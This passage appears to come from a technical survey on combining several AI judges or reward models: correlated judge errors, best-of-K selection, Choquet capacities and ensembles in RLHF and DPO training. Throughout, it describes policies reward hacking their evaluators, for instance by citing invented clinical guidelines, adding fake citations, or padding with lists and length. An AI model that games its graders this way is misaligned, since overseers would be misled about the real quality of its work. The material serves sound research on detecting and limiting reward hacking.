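Within each row, every judge or pair of judges is equally likely to be wrong. In both panels, each judge is wrong half the time and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time. Their errors are therefore uncorrelated, and the formula gives three effective judges for both panels. Yet the three judges are never all wrong at once in panel A, while in panel B they are all wrong a quarter of the time. Fully independent judges would all be wrong an eighth of the time.

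Shared error tends to produce panels more like B. Chen models it by supposing that a fraction π of questions defeat every judge, and that on the rest each judge errs independently with probability α. All m judges then fail with probability

$$\pi+(1-\pi)\,\alpha^m$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. If π is 5 percent and α is 20 percent, the correlation between two judges' errors is only 0.17. By that measure, nine judges are equivalent to nearly four independent ones, but all nine still fail together on 5 percent of questions.

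Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. A simpler version, fitted only to the average correlation, was exact for pairs but underestimated the rate at which all 67 failed together by a factor of about 2.5. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because there were only 17 such failures, and mistakes in the answer key would inflate it. Chen found a similar underestimate on programming problems.

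Whether models all fail on the same question also depends on its format. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all 18 models tested failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. With dozens of models and only a few options, some model will probably pick the right answer by luck. These models were answering questions, not grading responses, but the same may apply to judges who only pass or fail a response. A lucky dissenting vote can hide the fact that none of the judges could tell whether the response was correct.

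Chen's example has a direct consequence for capacities that give mass only to single judges and pairs. As *An outranking Choquet integral formulation for multi-criteria sorting problems with heterogeneous scales* (2019) notes, such a capacity can represent interaction between two criteria but not among three or more. Suppose a response is bad, and a judge scores it 1 if fooled and 0 otherwise. The lowest score in a group is 1 only if the response fools every judge in the group, so the average combined score is

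$$\mathbb{E}[C_v]=\sum_A m(A)\,P(\text{every judge in }A\text{ is wrong})$$

If only single judges and pairs have mass, the average for bad responses is the same with panels A and B, whatever the masses are. The minimum puts all the mass on the full panel and gives bad responses an average of 0 with panel A and 0.25 with panel B. The example capacity puts a mass of 0.2 on the full panel and gives averages of 0.30 and 0.35.

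Moving mass from pairs to the full panel therefore lowers the scores of bad responses with panel A but not with panel B. With either panel, it also makes one judge's mistaken objection to a good response count for more. A developer can't tell from pairwise correlations whether the benefit outweighs this drawback.

Panels with the same average score can also carry different risks. With a third of the mass on each pair, panel A gives a bad response a score of 1/3 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, while panel B gives it a score of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the developer accepts anything above one half, panel A lets no bad responses through and panel B lets through a quarter of them. The developer can tell which kind of panel they have only by counting joint failures on responses of known quality, and ruling out rare failures takes many labels. Chen found no joint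 failures in 130 questions, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 percent.

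## Searching for high scores

Judges' errors matter more once a system searches for high scores. In best-of-K, a response can have the highest combined score because it is good or because the panel overrates it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

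The effect can occur even when the judges are unbiased. Suppose target quality and the combined error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest of 32 combined scores then averages 2.93. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of that average, about 1.46, even though the error of a randomly chosen response averages zero.

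A longer search still improves quality in this example, since half of every gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality falls only if the highest scores come increasingly from error, for instance because a rare trick scores higher than good work can. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-K and similar methods, expected quality either moves in one direction as the search grows or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, a single value of K is best, and they give a procedure for finding it from responses of known quality.

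### A bound on the overstatement

Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much error a search can select. Write the combined score of response k as

$$R_k=q_k+b+z_k$$

Here qₖ is target quality, b is the average combined error over responses to this prompt, and zₖ is the rest of the error, which averages zero. Like the prompt constants discussed earlier, b doesn't affect which response wins. The main assumption is that some number v satisfies, for every λ,

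$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k}\ \le\ e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

A normal error meets this condition with v equal to its variance. For other errors, v is never smaller than the variance and can be much larger. For any positive λ,

$$\mathbb{E}\max_k z_k\ \le\ \frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\max_k z_k}\ \le\ \frac1\lambda\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k}\ \le\ \frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

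The first step is Jensen's inequality, the second replaces the largest of K positive terms with their sum, and the third uses the assumption. The right-hand side is smallest when λ is the square root of 2 log K / v. Since the chosen response's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{chosen}}-q_{\text{chosen}}\right]\ \le\ b+\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The table applies this to 32 responses scored by judges whose errors each have variance 1. The last two columns give the actual averages if quality and errors are normally distributed and quality also has variance 1.

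| Panel | v | Bound, apart from b | Overstatement | Quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Four judges, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 1.62 |
| Four independent judges | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.85 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would lower the bound only to 1.86. The bound grows slowly as the search gets larger, by a factor of 1.41 when K goes from 32 to 1,024. It is also loose, since the average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of the bound in Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K.

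A similar argument limits the quality lost by not choosing the best of the K responses. The chosen response has the highest score, so its quality can fall short of the best response's by at most the difference between their scoring errors. That difference averages at most twice the bound, or 5.27 for one judge. In the table, the actual average loss for one judge is only 0.61, compared with the quality of 2.07 that perfect scoring would achieve. Replacing one judge with four independent ones improves the scores more than the choices, reducing the overstatement by 1.00 but raising quality by only 0.39.

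The derivation doesn't require the K errors to be independent, and it applies to any fixed rule once v describes that rule's combined error. The condition on v is harder to check. Suppose each response has one chance in a thousand of hitting a flaw worth 10 points and otherwise has no error. The variance is only 0.1, and using it as v would bound the overstatement at 1.2 points for a search over 1,000 responses. But the search hits the flaw 63 percent of the time, so the largest error averages 6.3 points. The smallest v that meets the condition is about 7.2, which raises the bound to 10 points, the size of the flaw. A developer who estimates the variance from a few hundred ordinary responses will probably not see the flaw.

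A search can also be adaptive, using earlier scores to choose what to try next. Afrin and Shihab show that the same bound holds if, whatever the earlier results, the next response's error still averages zero and meets the same condition. A successful adaptive search tends to violate this requirement. After finding that an invented clinical guideline earns 5 extra points on the ibuprofen question, the search can cite one in every later response, and the errors of those responses will no longer average zero.

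### When the mean is the best rule

Pessimism doesn't help against ordinary noise. Take the earlier split of each score into quality, shared error and judge-specific error, rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ. Suppose that all the parts are normal and independent with mean zero, that the judges are equally noisy, and that the K responses are independent draws. The gap between one judge's score and the panel's mean is uⱼ − ū. For normal errors of equal variance, these gaps are independent of ū, and they don't involve q or c at all. They therefore contain no information about quality, and for n judges

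$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid r_1,\dots,r_n]=\mathbb{E}[q\mid\bar r]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(u)/n}\ \bar r$$

The response with the highest mean score also has the highest expected quality, so no convex capacity or other rule that uses only the scores can do better on average. Unnecessary pessimism lowers quality only modestly, though. With three independent judges, 32 responses and the variances used above, choosing by the mean gives an average quality of 1.79, and choosing by the minimum gives about 1.7.

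A weighted mean is still the best rule under these assumptions if some judges are noisier or more closely related than others. Afrin and Shihab note that the weights that minimise error variance are proportional to the row sums of the inverse covariance matrix of the errors. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) derives a similar formula for questions with two possible answers. This formula also gives more weight to judges that separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. Both formulas give equal weights to interchangeable judges.

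In the running example, judges 1 and 2 share a base model. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.75, judge 3's errors are independent of theirs, and all three are equally noisy. The best weights are then 0.27, 0.27 and 0.47, which happen to be the Shapley values of the example capacity. They reduce the error variance only from 0.50 with equal weights to 0.47. A developer who knows the covariance on the responses that the search will produce can account for related judges without a capacity. The case for a capacity depends on the developer not knowing this covariance, or on the errors being far from normally distributed.

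### When search finds a flaw in one judge

Suppose a certain phrase adds 10 points to judge 1's score and nothing to the other two judges' scores. The phrase raises the mean by 3.33, but it can raise the minimum only if judge 1 gave the lowest score. A response that deserves a 3 from every judge can then score (13, 3, 3). Its mean of 6.33 beats that of a response that scores (6, 6, 6) without the phrase, but its minimum is still 3.

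The example capacity gives the flawed response 3 + 10 × 0.1 = 4, or 5 if the flaw is in judge 3 instead. A rule therefore protects against a single flawed judge by giving single judges low weights, which it can do without being as pessimistic as the minimum. CVaR over the lowest two-thirds of the scores gives single judges no weight and would also value the response at 3, as would the median.

This matters more in longer searches. If 1 percent of responses trigger the flaw, 32 draws will include at least one of them 27 percent of the time, and 512 draws will 99 percent of the time. The developer then chooses between a small, steady loss from ignoring useful scores and a large loss that becomes nearly certain as K grows.

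A judge can also score a good response too low. If judge 1 scores the response 10 points too low, the minimum can fall by 10, while the mean falls by 3.3. This usually does less harm than scoring a bad response too high, because the system can return another good response instead. It does much more harm when only one of the K responses is good.

### A test of every panel from five judges

Afrin and Shihab compared several rules on the same responses. They formed all 31 possible panels from five reward models, three built on DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. An answer had quality 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. They used 120 problems to fit the rules, 80 to estimate error variance and 120 for the final test.

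The panel of five judges chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overstatement by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139) after prompt constants were removed. With all five judges and 32 answers, the choice of rule made little difference to quality.

| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, picked beforehand | 9 |
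| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Covariance weights, none negative | 13 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 13 |

No rule was statistically distinguishable from the plain mean. The three rules at the bottom of the table each got one more problem right than the mean did, and the interval for that difference is −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The best single judge overstated its chosen answers by 0.104 more than the mean did. Covariance weighting was the only alternative that didn't overstate its chosen answers more than the mean did.

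This was a weak test of pessimism. Only 3 percent of the answers were correct, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had any correct answer among the 32, so the test could easily have missed an improvement from 10 to 14 percent. When correct answers are this rare, taking the minimum can also reject the only correct one because of a single unfair low score. The search was short and did not adapt, so it may never have found the kind of flaw that pessimism protects against. The comparison also didn't test whether a capacity that gives related judges a lower joint weight would help.

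*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious rule in the table, models the judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and hidden influences, such as length or style, that can affect many judges at once. The version in this test looks for a few hidden factors that explain how the scores vary together, treats the strongest as quality, and weights each judge by its connection to that factor. Across 12 fixed benchmarks with 11 to 20 language models as judges, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8 percent. Adding a fake citation to a response moved the CARE score by 0.23 points on average, compared with 0.33 for the plain average.

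CARE can reduce an error that judges share only by making an assumption about the error's structure, since scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the error from quality. It usually assumes that quality causes the strongest shared variation among the judges' scores. This may hold on a benchmark with a wide range of good and bad responses, but it is doubtful when 97 percent of the answers are wrong, because correctness then varies little and length or style could easily vary more. A search that favours one exploitable feature could also make that feature the strongest factor. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor represents quality when the assumption is in doubt.

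### Caution about unfamiliar responses

Best-of-K is hard to replace because it raises scores efficiently. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) found in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that it came close to the highest average reward possible for a given KL divergence in tests on safety and summarization. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that it is optimal for win rate, which measures how often the chosen response beats a comparison response. Even when judged by win rate, it is still prone to reward hacking, and the paper offers a simple variant that provably removes the problem.

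An earlier method builds caution into the selection itself. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-K suffers from overoptimization when K is large. Their alternative favours high-scoring responses but penalizes the distribution of chosen responses for moving too far from the model's usual one, and they prove that response quality doesn't decline as K grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object that this method penalizes unusual responses whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them, and so rejects some that are better.

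Yu and colleagues instead subtract a separate penalty from each response's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. The penalty is the network's squared error, which is larger on unfamiliar responses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 responses per question.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
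|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3 percent accuracy with a smaller search, but its accuracy fell as the search grew. The network was trained only on GSM8K responses, yet in the larger search it chose better responses on the two harder tests without the reward model than with it.

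Some of the penalty's gain may come from recognizing the expected format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000, but that answer had also ignored the formatting instructions. Still, unlike any rule that uses only the judges' scores, the penalty can lower the rank of a response that every judge overrates, provided the response looks unfamiliar. A response that cites an invented guideline in otherwise ordinary medical prose might not look unfamiliar, so the penalty could miss it.

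Another approach, soft best-of-K, chooses at random among the K responses, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. It protects against choosing a response whose score is too high, whereas a convex capacity rewards hedging between judges. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on simulated robots that choose each movement from up to 75 candidates. A verifier predicts the result of each candidate, and the researchers deliberately gave it errors. When the verifier underestimated how strongly the robot arm would respond, soft selection raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7 to 53.0 percent. When the error was random noise in the predicted positions of objects, the best setting gained only 1.3 points.

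They also tried a stricter rule that discards every movement the verifier predicts to be unsafe and takes the best of the rest. On the same saved decisions, with noisy position predictions, the rule chose 95 unsafe movements when given 5 candidates and 161 when given 75. The verifier had predicted that all of these movements would be safe, so no rule based on its predictions alone could have rejected them.

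## Training against the combined score as responses drift

Best-of-K can only return responses that the model already produces, but training changes what it produces, so a response that a search would rarely find can become the usual one. Suppose a certain phrase appears in one response in a million and adds 2 points to the combined score, while all other responses score the same. A search over 12,500 responses would find the phrase about 1 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy under the training objective from section one multiplies the phrase's odds by e²⁰, about 485 million, so the phrase appears in 99.8 percent of responses. With β at 0.2, it appears in only 2.2 percent.

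The weights of groups of judges therefore matter more in training than in a search. Suppose the judges otherwise agree, and the 2-point rise in the mean comes from a 6-point error by judge 1 alone. The example capacity reduces the gain to 0.6 points, and the ideal policy with β at 0.1 then uses the phrase in only 0.04 percent of responses. But if all three judges add 2 points for the phrase, the combined score rises by 2 under any capacity.

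Training also favours responses that exploit the same evaluator flaw on many prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained a policy against a checker that wrongly accepted some responses, with the rate of wrong acceptances held fixed. Before training, these responses made up 12.8 percent of the policy's output. When the checker accepted each one on only one prompt in 64, training reduced their share to 2.5 percent. When it accepted the same wrong response on every prompt, the share ended at 16.0 percent, and true accuracy was 84.0 percent instead of 97.4. The rise from 12.8 to 16.0 is within the variation between runs, but training clearly failed to remove the wrong responses. In training, a judge's odd mistake on one prompt probably matters less than a general tendency to overrate long or confident answers.

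As the policy changes, its responses become less like those the judges were trained on. Judges that agreed on familiar responses may then disagree, which lets a pessimistic rule penalize the new ones. But they may also all make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to penalize.

### Two early experiments with ensembles

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested whether a group of reward models, called an ensemble, would reduce overoptimization. They used Leo Gao and colleagues' set-up, which treats the scores of a much larger "gold" reward model as the truth. This model had 7 billion parameters in their experiment and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained five reward models with 44 million parameters each on these labels. The five had the same pretrained base and training data and differed only in their random seeds. In one version of the experiment, they flipped a quarter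 of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

They combined the five scores using the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. In best-of-K with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules beat the average single reward model on the gold score, by about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell as K grew under the mean, but not under the two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the variance penalty.

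Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in training. Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of quality. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced its final gold score.

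They also tracked disagreement, measured by the variance across the five reward models. With clean labels, the variance nearly tripled when the policy was trained on the models' mean. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times under the mean, but only about 20 percent under a variance penalty with λ at 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was apparently moving towards responses that some of the models overrated, which pessimism is well suited to preventing. But the gold model supplied every label, apart from the random flips, so the experiment left out any bias that human annotators might pass on to all the reward models.

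Later the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less encouraging conclusion. They pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and size, so they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained base, which take less compute to build.

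The 25 largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters each, had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretrained base gave that choice 2.63, and models with a different base gave it 2.35. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, because the preference data do not determine how a reward model will score responses unlike those in the data. PPO training further reduced the agreement between models, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

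These figures support giving judges 1 and 2 of the running example no extra weight for agreeing, since they share a base model. They also suggest that the choice of judges can matter more than the rule for combining their scores. In best-of-64 on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single model beat those of the untrained policy 85.3 percent of the time on average. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3 percent with a shared base and 90.0 percent with separate bases. Taking the minimum of the five separate-base models instead of their mean gave 88.3 percent.

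Eisenstein and colleagues reported PPO results for three ways of combining the judges' scores: the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. The table shows the scores that a much larger reward model gave to policies trained with ensembles of the smallest judges, which had 220 million parameters and were pretrained separately. A lower KL penalty lets a policy drift further.

| Task and KL penalty | Single judge | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
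|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| Dialogue, 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| Reddit summaries, 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| Reddit summaries, 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | −0.87 | −0.96 |

Every column gets worse when the penalty falls, but ensembles lose less than single judges. Penalizing disagreement didn't reliably help the policies that drifted furthest. It did worse than the mean in both low-penalty rows, although it did slightly better when the judges shared a base. The mean is the only one of these rules with a convex capacity, so the table is weak evidence about pessimistic Choquet integrals. Larger judges with separate pretraining did not show this kind of decline.

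That result depends partly on the evaluator, which was trained on the same preference data as the judges. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on those data, to compare responses. Reward hacking was more common according to PaLM 2's comparisons than according to the evaluator's.

They then looked for habits that the policies had picked up:

- In dialogue, about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data were lists. After training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were.
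- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. Annotators had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
- Policies trained to write factually accurate news summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, which made errors less likely but also made the summaries less informative.

Ensembles didn't prevent any of these habits, because all the members rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for familiar responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way.

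### What a larger ensemble can achieve

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give this finding a theoretical basis. They treat reward models as independent draws from the models a training procedure might produce, and consider the ideal policy for the mean of n of them. As n grows, the policy's expected target quality approaches that of the ideal policy for the procedure's average reward model. That average model equals target quality plus any bias the reward models share, so its ideal policy is also ideal for target quality if the errors average zero for every response.

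The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models halve it. The proof compares two reward functions r and s. If J(r) is the true quality of the ideal policy for r, and r* is target quality, then

$$|J(r)-J(s)|\ \le\ C_\beta\,\mathrm{SD}(r^*)\,\lVert r-s\rVert$$

The last factor is the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards over the reference model's responses. The distance between the average of n independent reward models and their expected value shrinks as 1/√n, and the bound gives the same rate for quality.

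The constant is much less reassuring, because its worst-case value is e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest reward in absolute value. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, that is nearly 5 billion. The constant is this large because the bound measures errors on the reference model's responses, before any drift. An error on one response in a million barely changes the root-mean-square difference, but training can make that response common. The theorem therefore guarantees the direction of improvement but does not guarantee a useful level of safety for a panel of five.

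It also covers only the mean. A pessimistic rule can keep a policy away from the best response however many unbiased judges there are. Suppose a response deserves a 6, and half the possible reward models give it 10 while the other half give it 2. As the ensemble grows, the mean approaches 6, but the average of the lowest half approaches 2. A rule that uses the lowest half would therefore prefer a response that every model gives a 5. This drawback comes with protection against errors that might not cancel.

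Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and two other common training methods fell well short of the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so developers do not quite get the theorem's ideal policy in practice. They did not test ensembles.

### Pessimism inside direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can also overfit the errors in its data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* gives a guarantee for PEPO, the method described in section four. PEPO trains several policies on separate parts of the preference data and takes the lowest reward they imply. A few labels that favor a rarely seen response by chance can make one policy overrate it, but this is unlikely to happen in every part of the data, so the lowest reward is seldom too high.

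The guarantee concerns how much data the method needs. For one prompt, let π* be a good policy that the method should match, and π_data the distribution of responses in the data. The required number of comparisons grows with

$$C^*=\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y)}$$

If the good policy always gives one response, and that response makes up 1 percent of the data, C* is 100. The guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on the largest value of this sum over all possible policies. If some other response makes up one millionth of the data, that value is at least a million. Pessimism therefore lets a developer rely on having enough data on good responses, without also needing enough on bad ones to establish that they are bad.

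The proof requires finite lists of prompts and responses, and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. It therefore covers errors caused by too little data, but not errors caused by annotators who consistently prefer the wrong thing. It also requires more policies than the experiments needed. Even for one prompt with two possible responses, the formula gives 16 policies for a 95 percent guarantee. In the experiments, two or three were enough, and adding more made two of the models perform worse because each policy then had less data.

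In the experiments, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and then stayed level. PEPO's win rate reached 76.1 percent with a Llama model and 87.2 percent with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7 and 82.8 percent for the better of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization. These results come from a faster version of PEPO that approximates the minimum one token at a time, which the guarantee doesn't cover, but they are still good evidence that a worst-case rule can help in language-model training when the models it combines learn from different data.

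### Ambiguity about the data

Another way to prepare for drift is to doubt the data instead of the judges. Distributionally robust training chooses a policy that does well even if the true distribution P differs somewhat from the distribution P₀ of the training data. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, consider every distribution in the set

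$$\{P:\ D(P\,\|\,P_0)\le\varepsilon\}$$

where D measures how far apart two distributions are, and ε limits the distance. The policy trains against the worst distribution in the set. This has the same maxmin form as a convex Choquet integral, but the adversary reweights or changes training examples, whereas with a capacity it reweights judges.

Robust training and convex capacities protect against different failures. Suppose 90 percent of the labelled comparisons come from users who want short answers and 10 percent from users who want detail. Robust training protects against a change in those shares, but not against labels that overrate invented citations in both groups. A capacity could help with the citations if at least one judge scores them low, but it contains no information about which users the system will serve.

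Sahu and Wells test three choices of D. With KL divergence or the related χ² divergence, the adversary can only reweight examples already in the data. With Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another, it can introduce new kinds of response. Their method trains the policy by regression on the difference in reward between two responses. It outperformed earlier robust and non-robust methods on three sets of tasks, including mixtures of preferences absent from training.

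These tests concern changes in what people want, whereas the drift in this section comes from the policy itself and continues throughout training. A developer who sets ε before training would have to predict how far the policy will move, because the protection covers only distributions within a distance of ε.

### Why a fixed capacity can become too trusting

A capacity has a similar weakness, because the developer chooses its weights using what is known about the judges before training. Suppose the labelled responses have at most five sentences, and quality rises by one point per sentence up to that length, then falls by one point per sentence beyond it. Judges 1, 2 and 3 have learned to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points per sentence.

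| Sentences | Scores | Minimum | Example capacity | Target quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (4.5, 5, 5.5) | 4.5 | 4.85 | 5 |
| 7 | (6.3, 7, 7.7) | 6.3 | 6.79 | 3 |
| 9 | (8.1, 9, 9.9) | 8.1 | 8.73 | 1 |

The judges disagree more about longer answers, so the capacity's deduction from the mean grows from 0.15 to 0.27 points. But the combined score for the nine-sentence answer is still 7.73 points too high. The deduction grows in proportion to the gaps between the judges' scores, so it is always 3 percent of the mean here. If the variance across judges tripled, as it nearly did for Coste and colleagues, and the relative sizes of the gaps stayed the same, the deduction would grow only by a factor of 1.7.

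Group weights can also become outdated. Judges 1 and 3 have a joint weight of 0.5 because they have different base models and the developer expects them to make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with separate pretraining all came to reward lists. If judges 1 and 3 both overrate lists by 6 points, the combined score of a list rises by as much as 3 points, even if judge 2 doesn't overrate them.

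The developer could make the capacity depend on the distance d between a response and the judges' training data. One version moves weight from the original capacity to the minimum as d grows. This helps when unfamiliar responses divide the judges, but it can't take the nine-sentence answer below 8.1. For that, the rule needs a low value f from outside the panel:

$$(1-\varepsilon(d))\,C_v(r)+\varepsilon(d)\,f$$

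Here ε(d) is the weight that the developer puts on all the judges having failed. If f is 2, and ε is 0 for the five-sentence answer and 0.8 for the nine-sentence one, the answers get 4.85 and 3.35, so the better one wins. For any one response, this is a Choquet integral over the three judges and one constant source, and its capacity is convex. But two responses with identical scores from the judges can now get different values, so the rule is no longer a capacity on the judges alone. The developer also has to choose f and how fast ε grows, and can't determine either from the judges' scores.

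### Closeness to the starting model

The KL penalty is the usual way to limit drift, but it measures distance from the starting policy, not from the judges' training data. The starting policy's responses can differ greatly from that data. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many language models, including GPT-4, and developers often use it to train much smaller models. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that developers want the policy to move when they have good reason to expect an improvement.

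In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that staying close to the starting model can even make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using DPO at three settings of β, the parameter that keeps the policy near its reference model. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. They used accuracy, the share of correct answers, as the ground truth. They measured damage by adding up the amounts by which the score exceeded accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting value. The total was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

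They propose that a high β leaves the policy with a narrow range of responses, so further training has fewer ways to improve the answers and pushes the policy toward responses where the reward models had little training data and disagree. Average disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09.

The rest of the evidence is weak. The variety of the policies' output, measured by entropy, was almost the same at all three settings. Responses at the highest β were slightly closer to the reward models' training data. The appendix contains a derivation that entropy rises with β, which contradicts the proposed mechanism. The gap between score and accuracy was mostly negative, and in one setting it swung to about −3 million, so dividing by starting values may have distorted the measure. The same β also set the strength of the KL penalty during the later training, so the three runs differed in more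 than their starting points. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the finding needs testing in more settings and on other model families. The experiment also provides little evidence about pessimistic ways of combining judges, since the later training maximized a mean. Still, it gives developers a reason to measure distance from the judges' data directly instead of assuming that a strong KL penalty will keep that distance small.

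### Measuring distance from the judges' data

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure this distance for a single reward model. Just before it computes a score, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers. Zhang and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a response with embedding e as

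$$U=b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over the responses in the training data, I is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive constant and b sets the overall scale. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, 99 training responses have the embedding (1, 0), three have (0, 1), and λ is 1. M then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one at (0, 1) has 0.5b, because the data contain far fewer responses like it. A response at (3, 0) has 0.3b, because it lies further out in a familiar direction.

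Tests of the estimate, U, used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. During PPO training, U generally rose as the reward model's score diverged from the gold score. On Reddit summaries, U tracked this divergence better than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did. The theorem justifying U assumes an infinitely wide network, so these tests support U more persuasively than the theorem does.

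Zhang and colleagues' training method, AdvPO, searches for the least favourable weights on the embedding's numbers within a region around the estimated weights. It applies one set of weights to the policy's average reward, measured relative to the average reward of a set of reference responses. This is the per-policy calculation from section three, and they prove that it is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately.

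In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and people, AdvPO's Reddit summaries won 75 percent of the time against those of ordinary PPO and lost 18 percent. On a dialogue dataset, AdvPO won 31 percent of comparisons, lost 20 percent and tied the rest. It beat a version that used U to penalize each response separately by 67 to 30 percent on summaries. Much of that advantage may come from the reference responses, since AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74 to 17 percent.

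A panel could use the same estimate by subtracting each judge's uncertainty from its score before applying the capacity. Translation invariance, which prevents a capacity from removing shared error, is useful here because it also preserves a shared penalty. If the subtraction lowers every judge's score for an unfamiliar response by 4 points, the combined score also falls by 4. But estimating the uncertainty requires each judge's embeddings and training data, which developers rarely have for a commercial language-model grader. The estimate also misses a flawed response if its embedding is similar to those of good responses.

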